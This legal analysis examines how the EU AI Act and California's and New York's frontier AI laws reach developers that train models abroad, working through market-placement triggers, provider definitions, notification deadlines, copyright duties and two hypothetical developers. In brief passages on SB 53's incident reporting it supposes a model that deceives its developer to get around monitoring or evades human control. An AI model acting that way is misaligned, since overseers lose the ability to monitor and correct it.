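# Why market-placement triggers give frontier AI laws extraterritorial reach

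## What does it mean to attach a duty to the market instead of to training?

Frontier AI laws govern the most capable general-purpose AI models, which a few companies build at great expense. The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024, and in 2025 California followed with SB 53 and New York with the RAISE Act. All three require developers to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. The two American laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. The AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which it presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" and applies its strictest duties for models.

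Each of these legislatures has power over one territory, while the companies, their data centres and their customers may be anywhere. A law on frontier models therefore needs a trigger, the fact that makes its duties apply to a developer. The trigger could be training a model in the territory or offering a model to customers there. The choice of trigger largely determines which foreign developers the law can reach. What those developers must do is a separate choice, though the two are easily confused.

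### The stages of a model's life

In planning, the developer decides how large the model will be, what data will go into it and how much computing power to buy or rent. During training, thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts its data well, and further rounds shape how it responds to users. Testing measures what the model can do and what harm it might cause. In internal use, the developer uses the model inside the company, for instance to write code, without offering it to others. At release, the developer offers the model to outsiders, as an online service or as a file they can download and run. These stages overlap, since developers test during training, start using models internally before testing ends, and often continue training after release.

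Developers don't have to train and supply a model from one country. Engineers can plan and control a training run from one city while the chips sit in a data centre on another continent, and customers can reach the finished model over the same networks. Shemtov's *Against Extraterritorial Reach* describes this separation as routine, with developers training on data from several jurisdictions, often outside the countries where they later sell the result. The paper is about AI and copyright in general, but the technical point also holds for frontier models.

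A company can move training to another country more easily than it can move release. Although training needs the most physical resources, including buildings, chips and a great deal of electricity, the developer chooses the site. Release needs little equipment in the country of sale, but a company that wants French customers has to sell in France.

### Three things a law can attach to

A legislature can use a training-location trigger, under which the duty applies whenever a developer trains a model within the territory, regardless of who owns the company or where it sells.

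A law can instead attach the duty to the developer's seat, meaning the country where the company is registered or has its head office. The duty then also applies to what the company does abroad. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* explains that the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act works this way. The Act forbids bribery of foreign officials by, among others, businesses organised under US law or with their principal place of business in the United States.

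A legislature can instead use a market-placement trigger, which attaches the duty when a developer offers a model to users or businesses in the territory, regardless of where the data centre is. The AI Act does this. Its text, in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), covers those who place general-purpose models on the Union market "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". How far the California and New York laws do the same is an open question.

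Securities law shows how much the choice can matter. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that the main federal rule against securities fraud depends on where the purchase or sale takes place. The California Supreme Court, by contrast, held that the state's corresponding statute covers fraudulent conduct in California wherever the transaction occurs. A swindler who works from Los Angeles and sells only in London therefore falls under the California statute but not the federal rule. The reverse is true if the swindler commits the same fraud from London and sells in New York.

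A law may also combine triggers, or add thresholds unrelated to place. The California and New York laws reserve some duties for a "large frontier developer", whose group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. This revenue threshold does not connect a company to either state, so another part of the law has to.

The market is harder to locate for online services than for physical goods, because the developer's servers, staff and bank may all be abroad, with only the customer inside the territory. The legal scholar Joanne Scott divides the triggers of EU law into older and newer kinds. *The new EU 'extraterritoriality'* (Scott, 2014) names conduct, nationality and presence as the established triggers. *The Mirage of Territoriality* (Blažo, 2025) lists the newer ones from Scott's analysis as effects within the Union, attempts to evade its rules, and transactions with a person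 established there. A remote sale of model access looks partly like conduct in the territory and partly like a transaction with someone established there, so it probably falls near the border between Scott's two groups. The AI Act's definitions address some of this difficulty. A provider makes a model available when it supplies the model for distribution or use "on the Union market" as part of its business, whether or not it charges. This appears to make the place of use count, rather than the location of the server.

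### Trigger and content

The trigger determines whether a duty applies to a developer, and the content of the duty is what the developer must do. The content may concern conduct in a different place from the trigger. For example, a sale in Paris can trigger a duty about how the company trained the model in Texas.

Other pairings are possible. A law with a training-location trigger could forbid a company that trains a model in Texas from selling it anywhere in the world until it has run certain tests. A law with a market-placement trigger could require only a notice in French for French users, which would have almost no effect on foreign training. We can therefore tell from the label "market-based" which developers a law covers, but not whether it affects training at all.

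REACH, the EU's chemicals law, attaches a duty to market placement that requires data from earlier work. *Registration*, a guidance page from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, describes the principle as "No Data No Market", under which a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance per year must register data on its properties and hazards before placing it on the market. That data may come from a laboratory outside the EU.

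Chemicals data, however, mostly describe the product, whereas a duty about training concerns how the product was made. EU timber law is a closer parallel because it also looks at production. *The Extraterritorial Reach of EU Environmental Law and Access to Justice* (Hadjiyianni, 2017) explains that, under the 2010 regulation, whoever first places timber on the EU market must gather information about it, assess the risk that it was harvested illegally, and reduce that risk if it is more than negligible. This applies even if the trees were felled in a rainforest outside Europe. The regulation judges legality by the law of the country of harvest, so the EU polices foreign conduct without writing the standard for it. A law on frontier models could in principle do the same, but few countries yet have training standards it could use.

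A market-placement trigger applies only when a model is released, but a developer that plans to sell the model may have to start complying long before then. If the duty includes an account of the training data, a company that kept no records during training will struggle to reconstruct them at release.

Legislators can also make clear what triggers a duty but not what it covers. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but whether this covers copying done abroad during training is disputed. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) notes that recital 106, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, appears to give the duty extraterritorial effect, while Article 53, which contains the duty, does not mention any. The Wolters Kluwer blog post *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* goes further, arguing that the recital broadens the duty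 beyond the article, although recitals cannot create duties of their own. On either reading, the trigger is placing the model on the Union market. Shemtov argues against using such a trigger to regulate training abroad, at least in Britain, merely because British users can get the outputs.

### Making rules and enforcing them

A state may have the right to make a rule for conduct abroad but no means of enforcing it there. International lawyers call the right to make the rule jurisdiction to prescribe. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to "induce or compel compliance" or to punish noncompliance, according to a definition that the American Society of International Law (ASIL) takes from an older American restatement of the law. A third kind, jurisdiction to adjudicate, is the power of courts to hear a case.

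States have a broad right to make rules. According to Transnational Litigation Blog, customary international law requires a "genuine connection" between the state and what it wants to regulate, and recognises six traditional grounds for one. The most relevant to AI models are territory, effects within the territory and nationality. A country has a territorial connection to training done there, a nationality connection to companies seated there, and at least a territorial connection to sales made there, perhaps with effects as a further ground. Several states can therefore have the right to regulate the same model at the same time, and customary law has no rule for ranking them.

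Enforcement is much more confined, because a government's officials cannot collect fines or seize servers in another country without that country's consent. EU chemicals law works within this limit by placing its duty on the importer. The Chemical Industries Association's *Non-EU Chemical Suppliers*, guidance from a British trade body, states that the importer carries the obligation because authorities in the European Economic Area (the EU and its close partners) cannot sanction businesses outside it. A foreign manufacturer may appoint an "only representative" in Europe to register in the importers' place, and the International Trade Administration's *EU REACH*, a US government page, reports that many American companies prefer this to relying on their customers.

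That solution does not fully apply to AI models. The law firm Freshfields' guide *EU AI Act unpacked #3* (2024) points out that the AI Act's importer and distributor roles exist only for AI systems, the finished products that companies build around a model, and not for general-purpose models themselves. For a model, the duty falls on the provider, which may have no office in Europe. The Act defines the provider as whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name.

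The choice of trigger affects what an authority can act against. If a developer trains in the territory, the authority can reach a data centre, and if the developer has its seat there, the authority can reach the company and its officers. A company that only sells there may have nothing in the country but customers. The authority can still threaten to cut it off from those customers, but the force of that threat depends on how much the company wants to keep them.

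### Extraterritoriality and territorial extension

Lawyers disagree about whether to call a market-based duty extraterritorial. In a broad sense, a law has extraterritorial reach if it affects conduct outside the territory of the body that made it. A duty about training in Texas that arises from a sale in Paris clearly meets that definition. Scott uses the term more narrowly in another 2014 article, *Extraterritoriality and Territorial Extension in EU Law*. She calls a law extraterritorial when it imposes duties on people who have no relevant territorial connection with the lawmaker. She uses "territorial extension" for a law that depends on such a connection but takes foreign conduct into account in deciding what the person must do or whether they have complied. Unlike an extraterritorial duty, a duty under territorial extension would no longer apply if the person lost that connection.

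By contrast, EU competition law applies to conduct abroad when that conduct will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the Union, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Comparing Extraterritoriality in the EU* describes. It can therefore cover a foreign cartel that has done nothing inside the Union.

The best-known example of territorial extension is a 2008 EU directive that required airlines to surrender emission allowances for flights to and from EU airports. It counted the whole journey, including the part outside European airspace. US airlines challenged the directive, but the EU's Court of Justice upheld it in 2011, reasoning that it applied only to aircraft physically in a member state and therefore under the Union's "unlimited jurisdiction". In a 2015 case on the transport of animals, the court held that EU welfare rules cover the entire trip when it begins in the Union,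 even if the route continues through non-EU countries.

Ryngaert (2015), in *Whither Territoriality*, is sceptical of this reasoning. He calls the local link a "territorial hook" and doubts that airlines have much choice about using it, given the size of the EU market. In practice, he argues, the strictest law then displaces the laws of states with an equal or stronger connection to the conduct. Blažo distinguishes the application of a law outside the territory from the foreign effects of a law that applies inside it, which this criticism tends to conflate. Both points seem right. Territorial extension accurately describes the legal structure of such a duty, but it does not measure the pressure on a foreign company. The airlines' defeat in court also did not settle whether the measure would be enforced. After strong protests from other governments, the EU suspended it while seeking an agreement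 at the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body for air transport.

Wang (2024) applies Scott's term to the EU's approach to AI and contrasts it with China's, which has a narrower territorial scope. Freshfields calls the AI Act's scope extraterritorial. The choice of term matters less than the limit a local link places on the law's reach. Hadjiyianni observes of the EU's environmental measures that conditions on market access do not restrict foreign conduct that never leads to that market. Companies may still apply EU standards to goods they sell elsewhere, but they do so for commercial reasons and not because EU law requires it.

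### Developers D and E

Two hypothetical companies serve as test cases for these laws. Developer D has its seat in Singapore. It trains a general-purpose model in Malaysia with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and sells access to the model in Paris, Los Angeles and New York. Its revenue in the previous year was $800 million.

Developer E has the same seat and revenue, and trains an identical model in the same place with the same amount of computation. It sells only to customers outside the EU, California and New York.

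## How does the EU AI Act bind a developer that trains its model elsewhere?

The AI Act binds a developer that places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the developer is based and wherever it trained the model. The relevant provisions are Article 2(1)(a) on the Act's scope, the definitions in Articles 3(3), 3(9) and 3(10), and Article 54 on representatives.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, amended the Act but left all five unchanged. It mainly postponed and simplified rules for AI systems, and in the chapter on general-purpose models it changed only a paragraph on codes of practice. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the scope clause and the three definitions with their 2024 wording.

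### From the sale back to the developer

Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to a developer, wherever it is based, if it is a provider and places a model on the Union market.

Under Article 3(3), a company can be a provider even if someone else developed the model for it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), if company A commissions a model from company B and markets it, A is the provider. If A builds a model and uploads it to an online repository that C runs, A is still the provider. If a consortium develops the model, the provider is usually the coordinator. A developer therefore can't escape the Act by hiring a contractor in another country to train its model, and the contractor doesn't come under the Act merely by doing the work. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, calls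 placing on the market one of the Act's "legal hooks", which attach duties to whoever effectively controls the AI's entry into the EU market.

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. However, the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

Under Article 3(9), placing on the market means making a model available there, in the sense of Article 3(10), for the first time. Earlier sales in Singapore or Brazil do not count as the first supply, because only the Union market matters. The Commission gives examples of how a developer can place a model:

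- offering it in a software library or package;
- giving access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model;
- uploading it to a public catalogue, hub or repository for direct download;
- supplying a physical copy;
- offering it through a cloud computing service;
- copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure;
- building it into a chatbot that people use through a web page;
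- building it into a mobile app that people get from an app store;
- using it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the Union.

A developer can serve users in Paris through an API or a web chatbot while the model stays on a server in Malaysia. This supports the view that the place of use matters rather than the server's location, although the Commission says each case needs its own assessment.

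A customer can also become a provider by modifying the model. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, that is more than 10^26 FLOP, which few customers could afford. Even then, the customer's duties cover only the modification, and the original developer remains responsible for the original model.

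Article 54 applies only to providers from outside the Union, which must appoint an authorised representative in the Union before placing a model on the market there. The representative is a person or company that has accepted a written mandate to carry out the provider's obligations. The appointment is compulsory, unlike that of an "only representative" under EU chemicals law, because no importer of models could carry the duty instead. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model carries systemic risk.

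Article 2(1)(c) also reaches foreign companies, but it applies to AI systems and does not mention general-purpose models. It covers providers and deployers in third countries when "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". If a consultancy in Singapore uses an AI system to write a report for a client in Munich, the clause may bring the consultancy and the maker of the system under the Act's rules for systems. It does not make the developer of the underlying model a provider of a general-purpose model in the Union. That requires someone to supply the model, alone or inside a system, on the Union market.

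### Duties that begin before the sale

Once a model is on the Union market, Article 53 requires its provider to have technical documentation, including details of the training and testing process and evaluation results. The provider must also give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

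A developer could write some of these documents after training, but other duties apply during training. Recital 114 calls for measures along the model's entire "lifecycle", which the European Commission takes to begin with the large pre-training run. This is the main run, on a large amount of data, that gives the model its general abilities, and it follows any smaller experimental runs. From the start of the main run, the Commission expects providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk continuously, with more thorough reviews at regular intervals and before important decisions.

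A developer that sells its model in Paris can have an EU duty to protect a data centre in Malaysia. Recital 115 extends cybersecurity protection to the model's "physical infrastructure", where appropriate, for the entire lifecycle. If the lifecycle begins with pre-training, that infrastructure should include the data centre where the developer trains the model.

The duties also continue after the sale. The Commission treats any later work the provider does on a model as part of the same lifecycle rather than as the creation of a new model. A developer that continues to train a model abroad after its European release must keep updating the documentation and assessing the risks.

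Article 52(1) sets the earliest deadline. A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, after a model passes the 10^25 FLOP threshold or it becomes known that the model will pass it. According to Recital 112, developers can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold, because training on this scale takes considerable planning and they allocate the computing power in advance.

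The Commission concludes that providers should estimate the total computation before the large run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, they should notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, they should track the computation and notify later if the forecast changes. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it. A provider may argue in the notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but this does not suspend its duties.

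### Can a company be a provider before it sells?

These early deadlines are hard to reconcile with the definition of a provider, which includes placing the model on the market. During training, nobody has done that yet, so it isn't clear who owes the duty. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development activity before a model is placed on the market. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, providers' obligations should likewise apply "once" the models are on the market.

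Read literally, these provisions require nothing of the developer until release. It would notify the Commission when it started selling in the Union, and anything it did earlier would be voluntary. But Article 52(1) would then lose most of its purpose, because its reference to a threshold that a model *will* meet would matter only in unusual cases, such as when a developer releases a smaller model and continues training it past 10^25 FLOP. Recital 112 seems to address a more common situation, since it explains what developers know before training ends.

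The Commission's approach makes more sense if a company becomes a provider as soon as it develops a model that it intends to sell in the Union. Article 54 uses the word this way, since it requires "providers" to appoint a representative before they place a model on the Union market. Recital 97 also states that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations, but that sentence comes straight after an exemption for internal use and may only limit that exemption.

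Relying on intention has two problems. First, the Act has another term for companies at this stage. Its articles on supervised testing, in Osborne Clarke's text, refer to "providers or prospective providers", while Article 52 does not include prospective providers. The drafters may simply have been inconsistent, but a developer's lawyers would certainly point this out. Second, intention is hard to prove, because a developer can train a model first and decide later whether to release it in Europe, or at least claim that it did.

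A compromise would treat the early steps as conditions for a lawful release. The Commission could not enforce them during training, but after the release it could examine whether the developer had assessed risks since the start of pre-training and kept the required records. This fits the last sentence of recital 97, under which the exclusion for earlier research and development does not excuse a company from complying when it later places the model on the market. It also resembles the EU's approach to timber.

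The compromise works less well for notification. Suppose a developer trains a model in 2027 for Asian customers only and first considers Europe in 2029. If releasing the model there made the original deadline apply retroactively, the developer would have missed it by two years, when it had no reason to think the Act concerned it. Starting the two-week period when the developer decides to enter the Union would be more sensible, but the deadline would then depend on the developer's intention again.

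Developers have to work with this uncertainty until the Court of Justice rules. It makes little practical difference for records and risk assessment, because nobody can go back and monitor a training run that has ended, so a developer that wants to comply at release has to begin during training under any of these interpretations. For notification, the interpretation determines whether the Commission learns of a model months ahead or only when customers do. A company planning a European launch has little reason to fight over this, since the notice is short and failing to notify can lead to a fine.

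A developer that never places its model on the EU market has almost no obligations under the Act. It is not a provider, so it does not have to produce documentation or appoint a representative. The only doubtful case is a developer that planned a European launch, missed the notification deadline and then cancelled. It was in breach for a while only if the plan, without a release, was enough to make it a provider. The guidelines tie notification to the estimated computation and do not mention plans to sell, but notification is still a duty of providers, and guidelines cannot extend the Act to companies outside Article 2.

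### Copyright and training under foreign law

The most disputed duty is the copyright policy required by Article 53(1)(c). In particular, providers must identify and respect opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. The directive permits people with lawful access to material to copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Rights holders can opt out unless the mining is for scientific research. If their work is publicly available online, they should opt out in machine-readable form.

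Recital 106 appears to extend the duty to copying abroad. Its purpose is to prevent a developer from gaining an advantage in Europe by training in a country with weaker copyright rules.

Copyright law alone would not produce this result. The legal scholar Alexander Peukert gives the example of a company that does all its data mining and training in Japan and then offers the model in the EU. A European rights holder sues because the company ignored opt-outs. A European court might lack jurisdiction because the copying took place in Japan. If it did have jurisdiction, EU rules would require it to apply the law of the country for which the rights holder claims protection. For copying in Japan, that is Japanese law, which has different rules on data mining, so the claim would probably fail.

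João Pedro Quintais, who wrote the Wolters Kluwer post on recital 106, retells this example in a 2025 policy brief for the Lisbon Council, a think tank that received support from Meta and Google for the project. He also sets out the opposing view of Giuseppe Abbamonte, who regards the recital as a "market entry requirement" that follows from Article 2(1)(a). On this view, a company may train in Japan under Japanese law, but it may sell the model in Europe only if it respected European opt-outs. Malte Stieper and Michael Denga go further, writing that the EU's copyright directives thereby acquire "direct effect" on private companies outside the Union. Yet according to Quintais, they too separate training from sale within copyright law itself, denying that a later sale gives the original copying a sufficient link to a member state.

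Quintais rejects the market-entry reading. He argues that Article 53(1)(c) requires compliance only with EU copyright law, which has its own territorial limits. A developer that copies works in Japan and follows Japanese law therefore breaks no EU copyright rule, and penalising it for lacking a policy against lawful copying would be unreasonable. He adds that a recital should not change the substance of a separate field of law. He is also unpersuaded by Eleonora Rosati's argument that EU law may cover foreign copying because it is functionally essential to a model that people later use in Europe. He points out that EU copyright law treats copying a work and making a trained model available as different acts with different rules.

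The answer depends on what it means to comply with "Union law" on copyright. The phrase may refer to the law as it applies, in which case a developer that copies only in Japan has nothing to comply with, or to the standard that the law contains, which a developer could meet anywhere. The first meaning fits the general part of the duty more naturally. The specific part, about opt-outs, gives the second some support, because a crawler in Osaka can detect and obey a French newspaper's machine-readable opt-out as easily as one in Lyon. One could reply that the opt-out has legal force only where the directive applies. Even so, the market-entry reading uses recital 106 to interpret a duty that the article already imposes on companies that sell in the Union, not to create a new one. This makes the reading stronger than Quintais allows, although its supporters still have to explain why legislators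 left such an important point out of the article.

Neither side has to claim that training in Japan infringes European copyright. Quintais accepts that disregarding recital 106 could at most breach the AI Act, which leads to administrative penalties and not to damages for rights holders. The market-entry reading has the same consequence, unless one takes Stieper and Denga's remark about direct effect literally. So the dispute is about what a seller in Europe has to show the Commission, and it does not change the Japanese company's position under Japanese law.

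An intermediate proposal would apply the duty only when the developer collected data from websites on servers in the Union. That would preserve a territorial link, but one that is hard to establish. Many websites store copies on servers around the world so that pages load faster, and a developer may not know which server answered its crawler. In *Wintersteiger*, a 2012 judgment on jurisdiction, the Court of Justice declined to rely on a server of uncertain location and required a definite and identifiable place.

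The European Commission's guidelines do not resolve the matter, though they lean towards broad coverage. They require a provider to apply its copyright policy throughout each relevant model's lifecycle, with no exception for stages abroad. But that lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and developers usually collect much of their data earlier. A strict reading would therefore exclude the crawling that opt-outs mainly target, which the Commission probably did not intend. Companies that only collect data and sell it to developers also have no duties under Article 53, because they do not provide models.

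A code of practice, which providers can use to demonstrate compliance, looked like another way to settle the question. According to Quintais, earlier drafts of the code for general-purpose models referred to recital 106 or suggested a voluntary form of extraterritoriality, but the third draft did not mention the recital. The July 2026 amendments made a code less suited to settling the question by removing the Commission's power to approve such codes through a binding act. According to a recital of the amending law, the codes also have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity.

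Court cases have so far addressed foreign training on other legal grounds. In 2026, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, against the AI music company Suno. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* reports that the court found that a model on German servers that has memorised songs contains unlawful copies of them, even if the developer trained it outside the EU. The court also accepted jurisdiction over acts in the United States, on a ground open only to collecting societies, and held that compliance with the AI Act is no defence. The judgment is not final. Its main finding is consistent with territoriality, since the unlawful copy was in Germany, but it means that training abroad gives less protection to developers who host their models in Europe.

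*Like Company v Google*, a case pending before the Court of Justice, includes two questions on training. In the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), dated 3 November, the court's adviser considers both questions hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, partly because nothing supports the assumption that Google used the claimant's articles to train its models. The opinion still discusses training outside the Union, but the court need not do so if it agrees that the questions are inadmissible. New legislation could also settle the point. The conference slides *Copyright and wrong* describe a proposal in the European Parliament's Voss Report to make copyright compliance depend on placing a model on the EU market, wherever the training occurred. They call the same reading of the current Article 53(1)(c) controversial.

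### Developer D

Developer D, the Singaporean company with a training site in Malaysia, sells access to its model in Paris. Suppose it collects its data in late 2026 and pre-trains the model for 120 days from 1 March 2027, using 3 × 10^26 FLOP at a steady rate. That is 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP per day, so D reaches the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP after four days. The table shows what follows if D plans the European launch from the start and the Commission's approach is right.

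| Date in 2027 | What D does | Consequence under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Reserves computing power for 3 × 10^26 FLOP | D knows that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP, and the two weeks for notification begin |
| 15 February | Sends its estimate and method to the Commission | This is the last day for the notice |
| 1 March | Starts pre-training in Malaysia | The lifecycle begins, and with it continuous risk assessment and security |
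| 4 March | Reaches 10^25 FLOP | Beyond this point, the presumption of systemic risk applies |
| 28 June | Finishes pre-training | D needs records of training and testing for its documentation |
| By 31 August | Appoints a representative in the Union | Article 54 requires this before the model is on the market |
| 1 September | Opens its API to customers in Paris | D places the model on the Union market and is a provider on any interpretation |

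If a company cannot be a provider before it sells, the notice would not be due in February. D would have to give notice when it opened the API on 1 September, and by 15 September at the latest. The duty to have documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content would begin the same day the API opened, but D could hardly meet it without records from the spring.

Copyright is D's least certain obligation. Suppose D's crawlers ran in Singapore, local law allowed the copying, and D ignored European opt-outs. On Quintais's view, D's copyright policy did not have to prevent this. On the market-entry view, D has failed to respect the opt-outs that Article 53(1)(c) protects, and it cannot easily fix this in September because the model has already been trained on the material. A cautious developer would therefore respect the opt-outs while collecting data, before any other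 step in the table.

In December, D trains the model further in Malaysia to improve its answers. The extra training is not a new placement on the market, but D must update the documentation and include the changes in its risk assessment.

### Developer E

Developer E trains on the same dates as D but never places its model on the Union market, so it does not have to send a notice, appoint a representative or respect European opt-outs under the Act. The Act does not apply to its training run, although its model may pose the same risks as D's. The rules on models still do not apply when one of E's customers in Tokyo sends the model's answers to a colleague in Berlin.

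Whether the Act binds E depends partly on what its customers do. If a Japanese company builds E's model into an app and sells the app in France, the European Commission regards the model as placed on the Union market and E as its provider, unless E has clearly excluded that market. If E enters the Union market itself in 2029, it will need documentation of a training run it carried out two years earlier without considering European law.

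## How do the California and New York laws reach developers outside the state?

Developer E can stay outside the AI Act by keeping its model off the Union market. There is no similarly obvious way to stay outside California's SB 53, because its definitions cover anyone who has trained a frontier model and no clause restricts the location of the training, the sale or the company. New York's RAISE Act has a clause on place, but it lists development and operation in the state alongside deployment, so the act isn't purely market-based either.

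California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. The governor signed the original Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the Act's main provisions with new ones, many copied word for word from SB 53. The two laws therefore impose much the same requirements, but differ on which out-of-state developers must meet them.

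### SB 53 names no place

AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines frontier developers and deployment without mentioning California. A frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 FLOP of computing power. A company therefore becomes a frontier developer when it starts a sufficiently large training run, even if it never sells the model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to an outside laboratory mainly for testing does not count.

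The $500 million revenue test for large frontier developers doesn't mention California either. It counts the whole corporate group's revenue, so a small frontier developer in Seoul with no American customers qualifies as large if it belongs to an electronics group that earns more than $500 million a year. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so an independent developer that earned $400 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until the start of 2028.

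Companies that bring a foreign model into either state are usually not frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that New York's definition, which is the same as California's, excludes companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models. Even a Californian company that retrains a foreign model probably has to use more than 10^26 FLOP itself to qualify, since the definition refers to the computing power that "the person" has used. Another clause adds the original training and later modifications together, so a state could argue that the company needs less. But as under the AI Act, importers generally don't take on the foreign developer's duties.

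### What triggers each duty

SB 53 mainly addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Those kinds include a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or evading human control. The table sorts the law's main duties by trigger.

| Duty | Who owes it | Trigger |
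|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report on the model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Being a large frontier developer |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | Being a large frontier developer and having made such an assessment |
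| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | All frontier developers | Discovering an incident that involves one of their frontier models |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Making a statement |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | All frontier developers, with an anonymous channel at large ones | Employing such staff |

Only the transparency report depends on deployment. The safety framework applies before release too, because it has to cover the security of unreleased models and the decision to use a model extensively inside the company. A critical safety incident can also happen before release, for example if a model, outside a test designed to provoke deception, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

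California's law does not explicitly tie even the transparency report to the state's market. A developer must publish the report when it makes the model available to any third party, including a customer in Jakarta.

Taken literally, SB 53 therefore applies to Developer E. E would have to publish a safety framework, send California summaries of its internal-use assessments, report incidents in Malaysia within 15 days and publish a transparency report before releasing its model in Tokyo. A court would be unlikely to enforce all of this, because California has a general rule on how to interpret statutes and the US Constitution limits which companies California courts can judge.

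### The presumption against extraterritorial application

California courts presume that the legislature did not intend a statute to apply to events outside the state. The Supreme Court of California restated this rule in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011). The presumption does not hold if the legislature clearly expressed a different intention, or if courts can reasonably infer one from the statute's language, purpose, subject matter or history.

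Oracle, a software company then based in California, employed instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona and worked in several states. The court held that California's overtime law applied to the days they worked in California, but it refused to apply the state's Unfair Competition Law to overtime they had worked elsewhere. That law covers "any unlawful" business act, but the court found nothing in its language or history to suggest that it operated outside the state. Oracle had decided at its California headquarters that the instructors were not entitled to overtime pay, but the court held that adopting a mistaken policy was not unlawful in itself. The unlawful act was failing to pay, and the agreed facts did not otherwise connect that failure to California.

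*Sullivan* makes a literal reading of SB 53 hard to defend. If "any unlawful" business act means an act in California, then "a person who has trained" a model need not mean a person anywhere in the world. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, by contrast, says that SB 53 does not expressly limit its scope to developers based in California and "therefore may have extraterritorial application". This is right about where a developer is based, since no clause exempts a company based in, say, Singapore. It is less convincing about conduct abroad, because a statute is presumed not to cover such conduct unless it indicates otherwise.

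The next step is to decide where the relevant event takes place, which is fairly easy for the transparency report. If D gives a customer in Los Angeles access to its model without publishing a report, a substantial part of the deployment happens in California. According to an analysis on JD Supra, a legal commentary website, California will probably apply the law to companies that sell AI products in the state.

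The question is harder for incident reports. Suppose D's model deceives D's staff in Malaysia during training, and D does not report it. It seems more natural to place the event in Malaysia, where D was running the model. California could argue that the failure to report happened in California, where the report should have arrived. But then a legislature could make any foreign event domestic by requiring a report about it, and the presumption against extraterritoriality would mean very little.

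A court can reach different answers for different duties. The court in *Sullivan* applied California's overtime rules to visiting workers but left open whether the state's rules on pay stubs and vacation also applied. A court could similarly require D to publish a transparency report but not to send summaries about internal use in Singapore.

There are also arguments for a broader reading. SB 53 tells courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and one of those is to inform authorities promptly about emerging risks to public safety. A model that escapes control in Malaysia could attack computers in California through the internet. A committee analysis by the California State Assembly describes the bill as aimed at developers of "the most powerful and expensive models", which is a description of the models and not of their location. But *Sullivan* also stated that the court would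 avoid an interpretation that raised serious constitutional questions if the wording reasonably allowed another, and SB 53's wording does. (Whether the Constitution lets a state set such conditions on foreign training is a separate dispute.)

The safety framework probably applies to a model that a developer sells in California, even if the safety work takes place abroad, because Californians use the model and the transparency report the developer must give them has to summarise assessments made under the framework. The framework probably doesn't apply to a developer with no connection to the state. The outcome is much less certain between these cases, such as when a company sells one model in California and keeps another for its own use in Singapore.

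The presumption against extraterritoriality does not protect companies that act inside California. Under the Supreme Court of California's *Diamond Multimedia Systems, Inc. v. Superior Court (Pass)* (1999), the state's securities statute covers a person in Los Angeles who defrauds buyers only in London. SB 53 would likewise apply to a company that trains a model in California and sells it only in Asia.

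### Which companies can a California court judge?

Even if SB 53 applies to a developer, the attorney general needs a court that has personal jurisdiction, meaning power over that company. A company based in California can generally be sued there over anything it does. Under the Constitution, California courts have power over other companies only if those companies have "minimum contacts" with the state. This requirement protects the territorial limits between states, as the Supreme Court of California explained in *Snowney v. Harrah's*, a case about Nevada hotels that sought customers in California.

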